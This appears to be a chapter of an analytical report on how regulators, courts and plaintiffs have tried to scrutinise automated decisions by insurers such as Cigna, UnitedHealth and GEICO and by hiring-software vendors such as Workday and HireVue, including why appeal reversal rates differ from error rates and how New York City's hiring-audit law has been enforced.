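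These terms should prevent a repeat of what happened to this customer, though they don't address why the tool picked her. The Attorney General was worried that the process would confuse lower-income customers in particular, but published nothing about what data the tool uses, how many people it selects or where they live.

An invented example shows why the selection matters. Suppose GEICO has 1,000 new customers in each of two districts, and the tool selects 100 in the first and 20 in the second. If one in five of those selected fails to send the right documents, 20 people lose their cover in the first district and 4 in the second. Clearer notices might halve those numbers, but people in the first district would still be five times as likely to lose their cover.

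GEICO could have a good reason to check customers in some districts more often than in others. It was asking for proof of residency, presumably because car insurance prices depend on where the car is kept, and some customers give a false address where insurance is cheaper. The state could test this by comparing how often the tool selects people in each district with how often the checks find a false address. If it has done so, it has not published the result.

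### Cigna's bulk denials

Press reports brought health insurers' automated decisions to wide attention. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum drew on internal records and interviews with former officials to report on Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. PxDx compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair does not meet preset criteria, a Cigna doctor can reject the claim without opening the patient's file.

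Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

Cigna objects to almost every part of this description. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company says that the review happens only after treatment, that it covers common and fairly cheap tests, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna rejects the claim. It also says that PxDx does not use AI or an algorithm, a denial it repeated in its formal answer to a lawsuit (Cigna, 2025). A procedure that applies preset criteria to claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. But Cigna is probably right that this one is simple, and understanding it would not require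 the methods used on Upstart's model. Patients could not see the reasons for these decisions because they did not know how little a doctor had done.

ProPublica reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, when several state and federal regulators were already looking into the practice. Patients sued Cigna in California that July. Their case depends more on a promise in their insurance plans that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary than on whether PxDx makes good decisions.

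The plaintiffs first had to show that PxDx had handled their insurance claims, and three of the six could not. A Cigna medical officer swore that everyone with a PxDx denial gets a separate letter naming the coverage policy applied, and that there were no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely hides its use of PxDx, in which case a missing letter would prove little, but they had no evidence that it does. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, therefore dismissed the three plaintiffs' legal claims about PxDx.

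A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, did get a letter stating that PxDx had reviewed his claim. He says he learned of the practice only from the ProPublica article. Cigna had rejected his claim in February 2018, more than five years before the lawsuit, but his plan allowed only three years to sue over unpaid benefits. Patients who learn about a system from the press may therefore be too late to recover the money. Other insurers have also denied that an algorithm handled the disputed claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*.

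The plaintiffs had more success arguing that Cigna had broken its promise. Cigna argued that it had kept its word because its doctors control PxDx. The judge, Dale Drozd, found that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan. Hilton reports that Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the case could continue, so he took the plaintiffs' account of PxDx as true, and Cigna can still dispute it.

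Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides signed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were testifying for this case and a similar one in Connecticut at the same time. Under the proposed dates, the two sides would still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

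### How UnitedHealth used nH Predict

The other system that drew press attention in 2023, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with a database of about six million others. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Most of the patients it assesses have Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Medicare Advantage plans must cover at least what Medicare covers.

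One document shows how a coverage decision could match a software prediction. The software projected that a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation, on 3 June 2019 would need 16.6 days there, based on the experience of similar patients. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth stopped the coverage on day 17.

A family's lawsuit against UnitedHealth describes a similar experience. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, adds that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the software's projections, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of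 16.6 days is about four hours. The target may have applied to an employee's average rather than to each patient, but it would still have given staff a strong reason to follow the prediction.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson's statement that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This could accurately describe the official procedure. But if employees expected trouble whenever they departed from the tool's projection, the projection could largely determine coverage even though it wasn't the formal decision. European judges dealt with the same problem when they asked how heavily a bank relied on SCHUFA's credit score.

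### What the Senate investigation obtained

In May 2023, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an inquiry into the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents, including committee minutes, training materials and internal emails. The majority staff's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), focuses on prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before a patient receives treatment. Insurers did not have to report separate figures on post-acute care, which helps people recover after a hospital stay, so the staff asked for them.

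| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All prior authorisation requests | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Post-acute care facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

A regulator who saw only the first row would have missed the rise in denials for post-acute care. If post-acute care made up 2% of all requests, for example, the 14-point rise in its denial rate would have raised the overall rate by less than 0.3 points. The Subcommittee recommended that the agency that runs Medicare collect denial rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jump.

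It is much harder to say how much of the increase nH Predict caused. The biggest rises came after UnitedHealthcare began moving its post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year of that arrangement. But UnitedHealthcare was introducing other automated tools at the same time. The Senate figures for nursing facilities also count refusals to admit a patient, whereas Lokken's family complained that the insurer stopped paying partway through a stay. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described an employee using nH Predict to choose where a patient should go after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

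The records are more informative about a different UnitedHealthcare model, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed staff review. According to minutes from April 2021, reviews in early tests were faster and a larger share ended in denial. The company said reviewers had found evidence against the treatment that they had missed the first time. That is possible, since a better review can properly lead to more denials. The minutes don't show whether anyone outside the project checked the extra denials, and a committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

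According to the documents, CVS calculated that denying requests for hospital and other inpatient care had helped save it more than $660 million in 2018. The company tested a model designed to approve as many requests as possible, and found that the model approved too many that CVS thought should be denied. In 2022 it shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

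Humana denied post-acute requests at more than 16 times its overall rate in 2022, but the Subcommittee could not establish how much of this involved automation. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which staff heard that such care was a "high-cost intervention". Investigators who looked only for a faulty algorithm could have missed this. The Subcommittee wrote that the denial rates were troubling whether people or software had produced them.

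In *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office announced a later demand for records from the same three companies, following new reports by the health department's inspector general.

### What UnitedHealth must disclose in court

The lawsuit by Lokken's family and another patient's estate began in November 2023 and is still at an early stage. As in the Cigna case, the surviving claims concern what the insurer promised. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the families allege that software made them instead. The court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' own cases.

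In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) specified what else UnitedHealth must hand over. It generally covers material going back to 2017, two years before the company says it started using the tool, so the families can see what changed.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Design | How nH Predict works, what it was for and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
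| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of employees who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care | Overall revenue and profits |

This is sensible for a contract case. If the families can show that managers punished employees for departing from the projections, they have good evidence that doctors were not really deciding, and they don't need the source code for that. But the families could win on that evidence without finding out whether the projections were accurate. Without the data and the rules, their experts cannot replay Lokken's case or check whether the tool underestimates how long very old patients need to recover.

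*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury. The families also want to recover part of the premiums they paid. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they objected that UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a new defence against this claim.

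### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth alleges that the company knew nH Predict had "a 90% error rate". The figure spread widely online, and did so again in September 2026 in posts that presented the lawsuit as new. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, explains that the figure refers only to denials that patients appealed. According to the complaint, about 90% of those were reversed.

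People who appeal are more likely than those who don't to have a strong case, a helpful doctor or a relative with time to fill in forms. The reversal rate may therefore reveal little about people who don't appeal, as an example with two hypothetical insurers shows.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 130 | 600 |
| Denials appealed | 120 | 120 |
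| Denials reversed on appeal | 96 | 96 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all denials that were wrong | 13% | 60% |

Actual figures for Medicare Advantage are consistent with a similarly wide range of error rates. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and that insurers reversed more than 80% of those, or about 10% of all denials. If every reversal corrected a mistake and all other denials were right, the error rate was about 10%. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, the rate was about 98%.

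A reversal on appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The doctor may have left out a record the first time and supplied it with the appeal. UnitedHealthcare employees who discussed their high reversal rates in December 2022 wanted to collect better medical information at the start, which suggests that missing paperwork was part of the problem. They also discussed using machine learning to identify the denials that patients were likely to appeal. The Subcommittee suspected that the company meant to correct only those cases, not wrongful denials in general. If an insurer did this, its reversal rate would fall, but patients who never appeal would be just as likely to get a wrong decision.

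The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. This matches a figure for 2021 denials from KFF, a health policy research organisation, but KFF studied plans that individuals buy on the federal insurance marketplace, so the figure is probably wrong for Medicare Advantage. According to the Senate report, patients appealed just under 10% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2022. That is still low enough to support the families' main point, that an insurer can make many wrong denials and rarely have to reverse them.

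Estimating the error rate requires an independent review of a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. The health department's inspector general did this for Medicare Advantage requests that insurers denied in 2019, and found that 13% should have been approved under Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered many insurers and decisions made with and without software, so 13% is not nH Predict's error rate. The rate for post-acute care could well be higher, because the inspector general listed it among the areas where wrongful denials were most likely.

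Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not directly measure the accuracy of nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need. A better test would compare its predictions with how long patients actually needed care. This is difficult if the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, because many patients then go home whether or not they are ready, and their records make the prediction look correct. Patients who paid to stay longer or won an appeal would provide useful evidence, although they too are an unusual group.

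### State Farm and the Los Angeles fires

Complaints about State Farm, a large home insurer, concern how much it pays and how quickly. William May lost his house in Pacific Palisades to the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. State Farm used a program called Xactimate to estimate the rebuilding cost at $1.35 million. May says the house was valued at $1.7 million when he bought it in 2017, and he blames the program for the gap. The comparison may be misleading if the 2017 value included the land, which State Farm does not have to replace.

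Capital & Main's *Amid Climate Crisis, Insurers' Increased Use of AI Raises Concern For Policyholders* reports May's case and the companies' replies. Verisk, which makes Xactimate, said the program uses AI to summarise information and label photographs, not to set the price of materials or labour. State Farm said it had paid more than $5 billion to families affected by the fires. May could be right that the estimate is too low even if Verisk is right about the AI, because an ordinary price database can also be wrong.

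Los Angeles County opened an inquiry after complaints like his. In November 2025 its lawyers asked State Farm for every document describing its use of AI tools in reviewing claims, including training materials and bulletins. This was a good first request because the county didn't yet know which decisions involved AI. But the county would also need the claim files to find out whether the tools had delayed or reduced anyone's payment.

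California's Department of Insurance, which has direct authority over insurers, announced an examination of State Farm's handling of fire claims in June 2025, after survivors complained about delays and repeated changes of adjuster. Examiners start with a sample of claim files, so they can establish that the company paid late or too little without first determining whether software was responsible.

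In an older dispute, homeowners in Illinois brought a class action in 2022 alleging that State Farm's claims-processing algorithms subjected Black customers to more delays. Since they could not see the algorithms, they relied on a survey of State Farm customers, in which Black homeowners reported more paperwork and longer waits than white homeowners. A survey can reveal a difference in treatment that no single customer would notice, but it cannot establish whether an algorithm, an employee or a difference in the claims themselves caused it. State Farm says its practices comply with federal law, and Capital & Main describes the case as still pending.

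### Lemonade's posts about customers' videos

In May 2021 the insurer Lemonade caused an outcry with a series of tweets about how it handled claims, though no one had complained about a decision. Its customers make claims by recording a video on their phones. The company boasted that its AI examined these videos for signs of fraud and could pick up "non-verbal cues" that traditional insurers miss. Readers took this to mean that software was judging people's honesty from their faces or manner. Critics objected that this had no sound scientific basis and could penalise people because of a disability, an accent or the colour of their skin.

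Lemonade deleted the tweets within days and called the wording a mistake. It said it used facial recognition to catch people who made claims under several identities, and did not let AI reject claims automatically. This seemed to conflict with what it had told investors the year before, that its claims software handled about a third of cases from start to finish, "paying the claimant or declining the claim" without a human. The statements could both be true if the company had changed its process or had counted rejections differently in each, but outsiders had no way to check.

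No regulator appears to have announced a finding or a penalty over the tweets. Customers sued instead, alleging that Lemonade had collected their facial data without proper consent, and the company agreed in 2022 to pay $4 million. The settlement dealt with consent, so it did not establish what the software looked for in the videos or whether the software had ever led Lemonade to reject an honest claim. An insurance regulator could have asked for the list of inputs to the fraud model and a sample of rejected claims.

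### What insurance commissioners now ask for

Each US state regulates its own insurers, and state commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In December 2023 the association adopted a model bulletin on AI, which has legal effect only where a state issues its own version. Pennsylvania issued one, and GEICO agreed to follow it.

Clark Hill's *Pennsylvania AG Settles with GEICO over Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the requirements. An insurer must have a written programme for acquiring, developing and using AI, overseen by senior executives. It must look for bias and correct it, and it remains responsible for tools it buys from other companies. During an examination or investigation, it must tell the department where it uses AI and provide detailed documentation of its models.

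The bulletin mostly applies existing insurance law to new tools. GEICO, for example, already had a duty to avoid unfair discrimination before the agreement. The bulletin is useful in practice because a regulator can ask for documents the insurer should already have. An insurer with no record of how it tested a tool would have trouble explaining why. That puts regulators in a better position than Massachusetts, which had to argue that Earnest's failure to test its lending models was unfair. But an insurer's programme can look thorough in its documents even if the tool treats customers badly.

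Examiners also need to know what to ask. In 2026 the association began a pilot in twelve states, including Pennsylvania, of a standard set of questions for insurers about their AI. The questions have four parts, and an examiner can use only those that seem necessary:

- how much the insurer uses AI, and for which decisions
- how it governs and tests its systems
- details of the systems that could do customers the most harm
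- the data that goes into them

The first part would help most with the cases described here. Pennsylvania learned about GEICO's selection tool from one customer who lost her policy, and several patients suing Cigna could not show that the company had used PxDx on their claims. A regulator with a list of every automated step could examine the riskiest ones first, without waiting for a complaint. Insurers have argued that the questions duplicate what they already report and could expose trade secrets.

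Insurers still supply the answers. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm, so by its own definitions either company could truthfully leave its most disputed system off the list. An examiner would do better to ask about every tool whose output an employee sees before refusing or stopping a payment, whatever the insurer calls it. Examination records are usually confidential, so regulators are more likely than customers to learn about particular insurers from the pilot.

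## Why have complaints about hiring software led to so few findings?

US employers generally don't have to tell job applicants why they were rejected, or even reply, whereas lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons or tell them how to get them. Job applicants also rarely know whether software screened them, which company supplied it, or how other applicants fared. Most therefore have nothing specific to complain about, and those who complain anyway struggle to prove that the software put them at a disadvantage.

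Suppose Grace, who is 57, applies for 40 office jobs and gets no interviews. Six of the employers use the same program to rank applicants, and their recruiters read only the top 50 applications. Grace doesn't know which six, and even if she did, she would also need to know how the program ranked younger people with similar experience. Each employer has only its own applicants' records, so none of them can see the whole pattern. The vendor may be the only company that could check whether the program ranks older people lower across all the employers that use it.

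An employer may be unable to help an investigation even if it wants to. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

The speed of a rejection is one of the few clues applicants have about how it was made. Some of the people suing the software company Workday were rejected within hours of applying and took this as a sign that no person had read their applications, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. They may be right, but a fast rejection is weak evidence of discrimination, because a simple screening question about work permits can also produce one.

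A lawsuit in California against another vendor, Eightfold AI, could give applicants more information about how they were ranked. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collected applicants' personal information from unverified outside sources without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success" (HR Dive, 2026). They argue that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute their credit reports, also covers these rankings. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates share or its customers provide. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could check their files for errors, though accurate data can still produce a discriminatory ranking.

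### New York City's hiring-software law

New York City passed a law in 2021 that was supposed to make hiring software more visible, and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day.

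The auditor compares groups using the same kind of ratio that Relman Colfax calculated for Upstart. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 for Asian women and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender. They would not show that a tool disadvantaged Grace because of her age, or another applicant because of a disability.

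Employers also have a lot of room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses the output to overrule a person. Suppose two companies buy the same ranking program. One gives the program's score 60% of the weight when it chooses whom to interview, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and splits the rest equally between a skills test and the recruiter's opinion. It doesn't need an audit, but an applicant can't tell it apart from the first company.

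According to ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, several clients of one adviser dropped their plans for an audit after the city published its final rules in April 2023, reasoning that people were involved enough in their decisions. They may have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check.

Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. No one can tell from a missing audit alone whether an employer broke the law. Some employers probably use no such software, others may have concluded that their tools fall outside the definition, and some may be ignoring the law.

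The published results may also be too favourable. An employer whose tool scores badly has a reason to stop using it, or to decide that the law doesn't cover it, rather than publish a score that a rejected applicant could take to a lawyer.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reported on the law's first two years. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

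The auditors tested the city's 311 line by calling in their own complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department, and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says that 3 out of 12 were routed correctly. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to submit the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

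Bad routing can explain only part of the shortage. If real callers were misrouted as often as the auditors were, two complaints would mean that about eight people had tried to complain in two years, in a city of more than eight million. The design of the law is probably a bigger cause. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page explains how to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But applicants are supposed to learn about the tool from the employer's notice. If an employer skips both the audit and the notice, its applicants have no reason to think there is anything to report.

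The department had also checked 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Several of the 17 could involve the same company, and no agency or court has confirmed any of them.

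The difference is still large enough to suggest that the department's checks were superficial. DLA Piper reports that staff did not use the department's enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when they made these decisions. Timko and Schmidt note that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had identified the 32 companies from audits the companies had published, so neither review covered employers that had published no audit, where the most serious violations are likely to be.

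The department did not agree that non-compliance was widespread. It said limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Six months earlier, its commissioner at the time had told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said there had not been many complaints, which by itself did not show that employers were complying.

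After the audit, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to publish clearer instructions for filing complaints, track complaints properly, monitor the annual audits, and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It said it might look at some of the potential violations the auditors had found, but it did not commit to investigating them fully.

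### Enforcement in 2026 and newer laws

New York City may become a stricter enforcer. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, took over the department in 2026, and the city has given it more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to expect more investigations and to inventory their automated hiring tools. The department does not appear to have announced a penalty under the hiring law in 2026, so it is too early to say whether it is enforcing that law more strictly.

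A city council bill introduced after the audit would create a separate office for complaints about AI. Hoodline reports that the office would run an online portal, publicise it, and recommend enforcement or refer cases to other agencies. This could fix the routing problem, but to use the portal, people would still have to know that a tool had screened them.

Other states are trying to tell applicants about the software that screens them. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027. When a tool's output is a substantial factor in an employment decision, the employer will generally have to disclose the tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses, and where the data came from. The trade name may be the most useful item, because it would let people who applied to different employers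 discover that the same program had screened them. Connecticut's lawmakers dropped an earlier proposal that would also have required employers to state the core reasons for an adverse decision.

Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for employers to use AI in covered employment decisions without notifying workers. The state had not settled when and how employers must give this notice, and by June it had postponed its detailed rules.

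### The complaints against HireVue

Even when the person complaining knows which company's software was involved, a complaint can end without a finding. HireVue sells software for recorded video interviews, and in 2019 its algorithms assessed candidates partly on their word choice, voice and facial movements. That November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to investigate. It argued that the scoring was unproven and impossible for candidates to check, and that HireVue misled people by saying it did not use facial recognition.

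HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. It said the visual data no longer added much because its language analysis had improved, and its chief executive said the feature wasn't worth the concern it caused. The complaint probably contributed to that concern, along with critical press coverage and a new Illinois law on AI video interviews. But the FTC does not appear to have announced any finding or action. HireVue's decision helped later candidates, but people whom employers had already rejected after a facial analysis did not find out whether it had affected their results.

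In March 2025 the ACLU and other lawyers filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. They filed it on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman known as D.K., who had worked for Intuit in seasonal jobs for several years, with good reviews. When she applied for promotion to a manager's role, Intuit asked her to do a HireVue video interview. According to the complaint, she requested a human captioner and Intuit refused. The company then turned her down and sent her feedback that included advice to practise "active listening".

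D.K.'s lawyers argued that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for people who speak English with an Indigenous accent or dialect. If software had scored her answers from a faulty transcript, the transcription errors could have lowered her score. Intuit and HireVue both rejected the complaint as entirely without merit. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said the complaint was based on a wrong assumption, because Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in this interview.

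If Friedman is right, the allegation that an algorithm misjudged D.K. fails, whatever the weaknesses of speech recognition. D.K. could not have known from the interview whether an algorithm was judging her. An investigator could check fairly easily by asking for the interview's settings and any score or transcript it produced. The captioning claim doesn't depend on the answer, because an employer may have to provide captions for a deaf applicant whether a person or a program judges the interview.

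Neither agency appears to have announced a finding on D.K.'s complaint. That is weak evidence about the complaint's strength, because federal law prevents the EEOC from publishing charges while it handles them. The public normally learns the details only if the complainant releases them, as D.K.'s lawyers did, or if somebody sues.

### Why the iTutorGroup case was easy to prove

The EEOC did get a result against iTutorGroup, a group of companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that in 2020 the companies programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One woman applied with her real date of birth and was rejected. She applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and received an interview offer.

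Her two applications amounted to a matched test and gave the EEOC an unusually clear lead. A fixed age limit in the software is disparate treatment, so the agency didn't need to run a regression, argue about proxies, or know how well the rejected applicants could teach.

The EEOC sued in May 2022, and the companies settled in August 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 rejected applicants, an average of less than $1,830 each. The companies also agreed to adopt new anti-discrimination policies and to invite the rejected applicants to reapply if they resumed hiring in the United States. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing, and because the parties settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

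The alleged rule was simple enough for a programmer to write in one line, so this settlement is a poor guide to how regulators would fare against a ranking model, though news reports often called it the agency's first over AI in hiring. Grace could not repeat the woman's test on most employers' websites, because their forms don't ask for a date of birth. A model might instead estimate her age from her graduation year or the length of her career. Removing 15 years of work would make her look both younger and less experienced, so a different result would not show which change had mattered.

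### Mobley v. Workday

A private lawsuit has so far revealed more about how hiring software works than any public investigation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring tools and was rejected every time. He complained to the EEOC, received a notice of his right to sue, and sued in federal court in California in February 2023. The EEOC supported his case in court but did not bring its own, and it has since closed its pending disparate impact charges.

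It is hard to tell from a long run of rejections alone what caused them. According to testimony that the plaintiffs cite, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and employers made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. If each application had the same independent chance of success, about 1 person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But real chances vary enormously, and someone who keeps applying for unsuitable jobs can be rejected 100 times without any discrimination.

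The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it may learn to prefer people who resemble current staff. They also argue that a CV can reveal protected characteristics. Mobley's CV, for example, lists Morehouse College, which is historically Black. Workday disputes the allegation about training, and told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That would be a good answer to the claim of intentional discrimination, but the judge, Rita Lin, has already rejected that claim. It is a weaker answer to the disparate impact claims, because a model can disadvantage a group without identifying its members.

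In July 2024 Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as an agent of the employers, who had allegedly delegated part of their screening to it. Otherwise, Mobley might have had to sue more than 100 employers one by one and show what each had done with the software. But Lin decided only that he had alleged enough to proceed.

### How 15,000 people joined the case

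In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley and four other applicants over 40 invite others to join their age discrimination claim. The order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), granted "preliminary collective certification". People have to sign up to join a collective action of this kind, whereas a class action generally includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out.

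Judge Lin found that the plaintiffs shared a common complaint about Workday's use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). This was not a finding that the software discriminated. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is low and that companies usually ask the court to revisit the decision after both sides have exchanged evidence.

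The two sides then disagreed about which products counted. Workday had bought HiredScore in 2024 and argued that HiredScore's AI features were separate from the ones Mobley had sued over. In July 2025 Lin included them and ordered Workday to provide a list of the customers that had switched them on. The list mattered because applicants had no other way to find out which employers used the features. But it doesn't show which applicants the software scored, or whether a recruiter considered the scores.

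According to KCCR, people who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020, and were at least 40 at the time, had until 7 March 2026 to join the collective. More than 15,000 did, but most of them could not have known whether they met the other condition, which was that Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday also argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had taken that view. Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026, partly because she found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation persuasive. If she had accepted it, the age claims would have ended without anyone examining the software.

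In the same ruling, she dismissed some claims under California law and a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, because the plaintiffs had not explained how the software would disadvantage someone with a physical disability. She allowed them to revise the claims. Three weeks later they alleged that the tools use career breaks, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, which often accompany conditions such as cancer and asthma. They also pointed out that Workday designs and controls the tools from its headquarters in California.

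Workday tried to have these claims dismissed too. At a hearing in June, Lin called its argument against applying California's civil rights laws "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She let the claims go ahead later that month (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Applicants must explain a lot about a system before they get access to it. The cancer survivor's lawyers, for example, had to describe a plausible way for the software to disadvantage her when they could not yet see what it did with her CV.

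### What the evidence still doesn't show

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. They contain Workday's arguments, not court findings, but they give details about the software that no rejected applicant could have discovered alone.

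| Subject | What has come out | What is still unknown publicly |
|---|---|---|
| The tools | Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters | Whether their results differ by race, sex, age or disability |
| The employers | Of roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' statements, 112 had switched on at least one of the tools | Which applicants each employer used them on |
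| The decisions | Workday says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject | How often they rejected people because of the tools' results |

Workday's best argument is that the plaintiffs can't connect most of the 15,000 people to its AI. Fewer than one in five of the employers in their statements had switched on a tool that the lawsuit challenges. The patients suing Cigna also could not show that PxDx had handled their claims. The objection is fair because someone the software never assessed has no grounds to sue over it. But the applicants lack this evidence largely because employers didn't tell them which tools they were using.

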